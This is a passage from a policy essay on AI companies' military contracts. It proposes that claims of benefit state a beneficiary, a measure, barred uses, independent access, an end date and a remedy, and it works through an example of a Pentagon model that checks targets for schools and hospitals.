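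The unit had been using the cloud system since 2022, according to the reports, but Microsoft acted only after people leaked information to the press. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. Cutting off the service may have inconvenienced the unit, but it did not delete anyone's calls or help anyone harmed by a strike. Microsoft also continued its other work for the Israeli military.

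OpenAI also says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. Termination is a serious threat when the customer depends on the product. But a company would first have to discover the violation, then give up a large contract and perhaps risk the treatment Anthropic received.

### What a checkable claim would state

A company that says its work with a government is beneficial could put the claim in a form that an outsider can test. It would need to state six things:

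- **Beneficiary.** Which people the system should help, including whether they are citizens, soldiers or foreign civilians.
- **Measure.** What should improve, by how much, and compared with what would have happened without the system.
- **Barred second uses.** What the customer may not do with the system or its data, in words that do not depend on the customer's own policies.
- **Independent access.** Who can inspect the records without needing the permission of the company or the agency each time.
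- **End date.** When the use stops unless the evidence supports continuing it.
- **Remedy.** What happens after a violation or a failure, both to the contract and for the people harmed.

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon a model meant to protect civilians near proposed targets by checking those targets for schools and hospitals. The company could promise that the model will flag at least 90% of the protected sites in a hidden test set, and that civilian deaths will fall per strike and in total, compared with similar operations without it. The contract would forbid using the model to nominate new targets. Congressional auditors with security clearances would read the logs and publish a summary. The agreement would expire after a year unless the model had achieved the promised results. If the model missed a school and a strike hit that school, the Pentagon would stop using the model until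 the cause was found. It would also publish the findings and compensate the families.

Some of these terms would be hard to carry out. Counting civilian deaths during a war is slow, and commanders would object to publishing anything that showed an enemy how to hide. But officials can release error rates while keeping target lists secret, and American government auditors and oversight boards already read classified files. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. That group could agree on what to record, although every member would represent either a buyer or a seller.

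A company that demanded such terms could lose the contract to a rival that did not. According to Lawfare, xAI quickly agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions. Congress could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same terms from every supplier.
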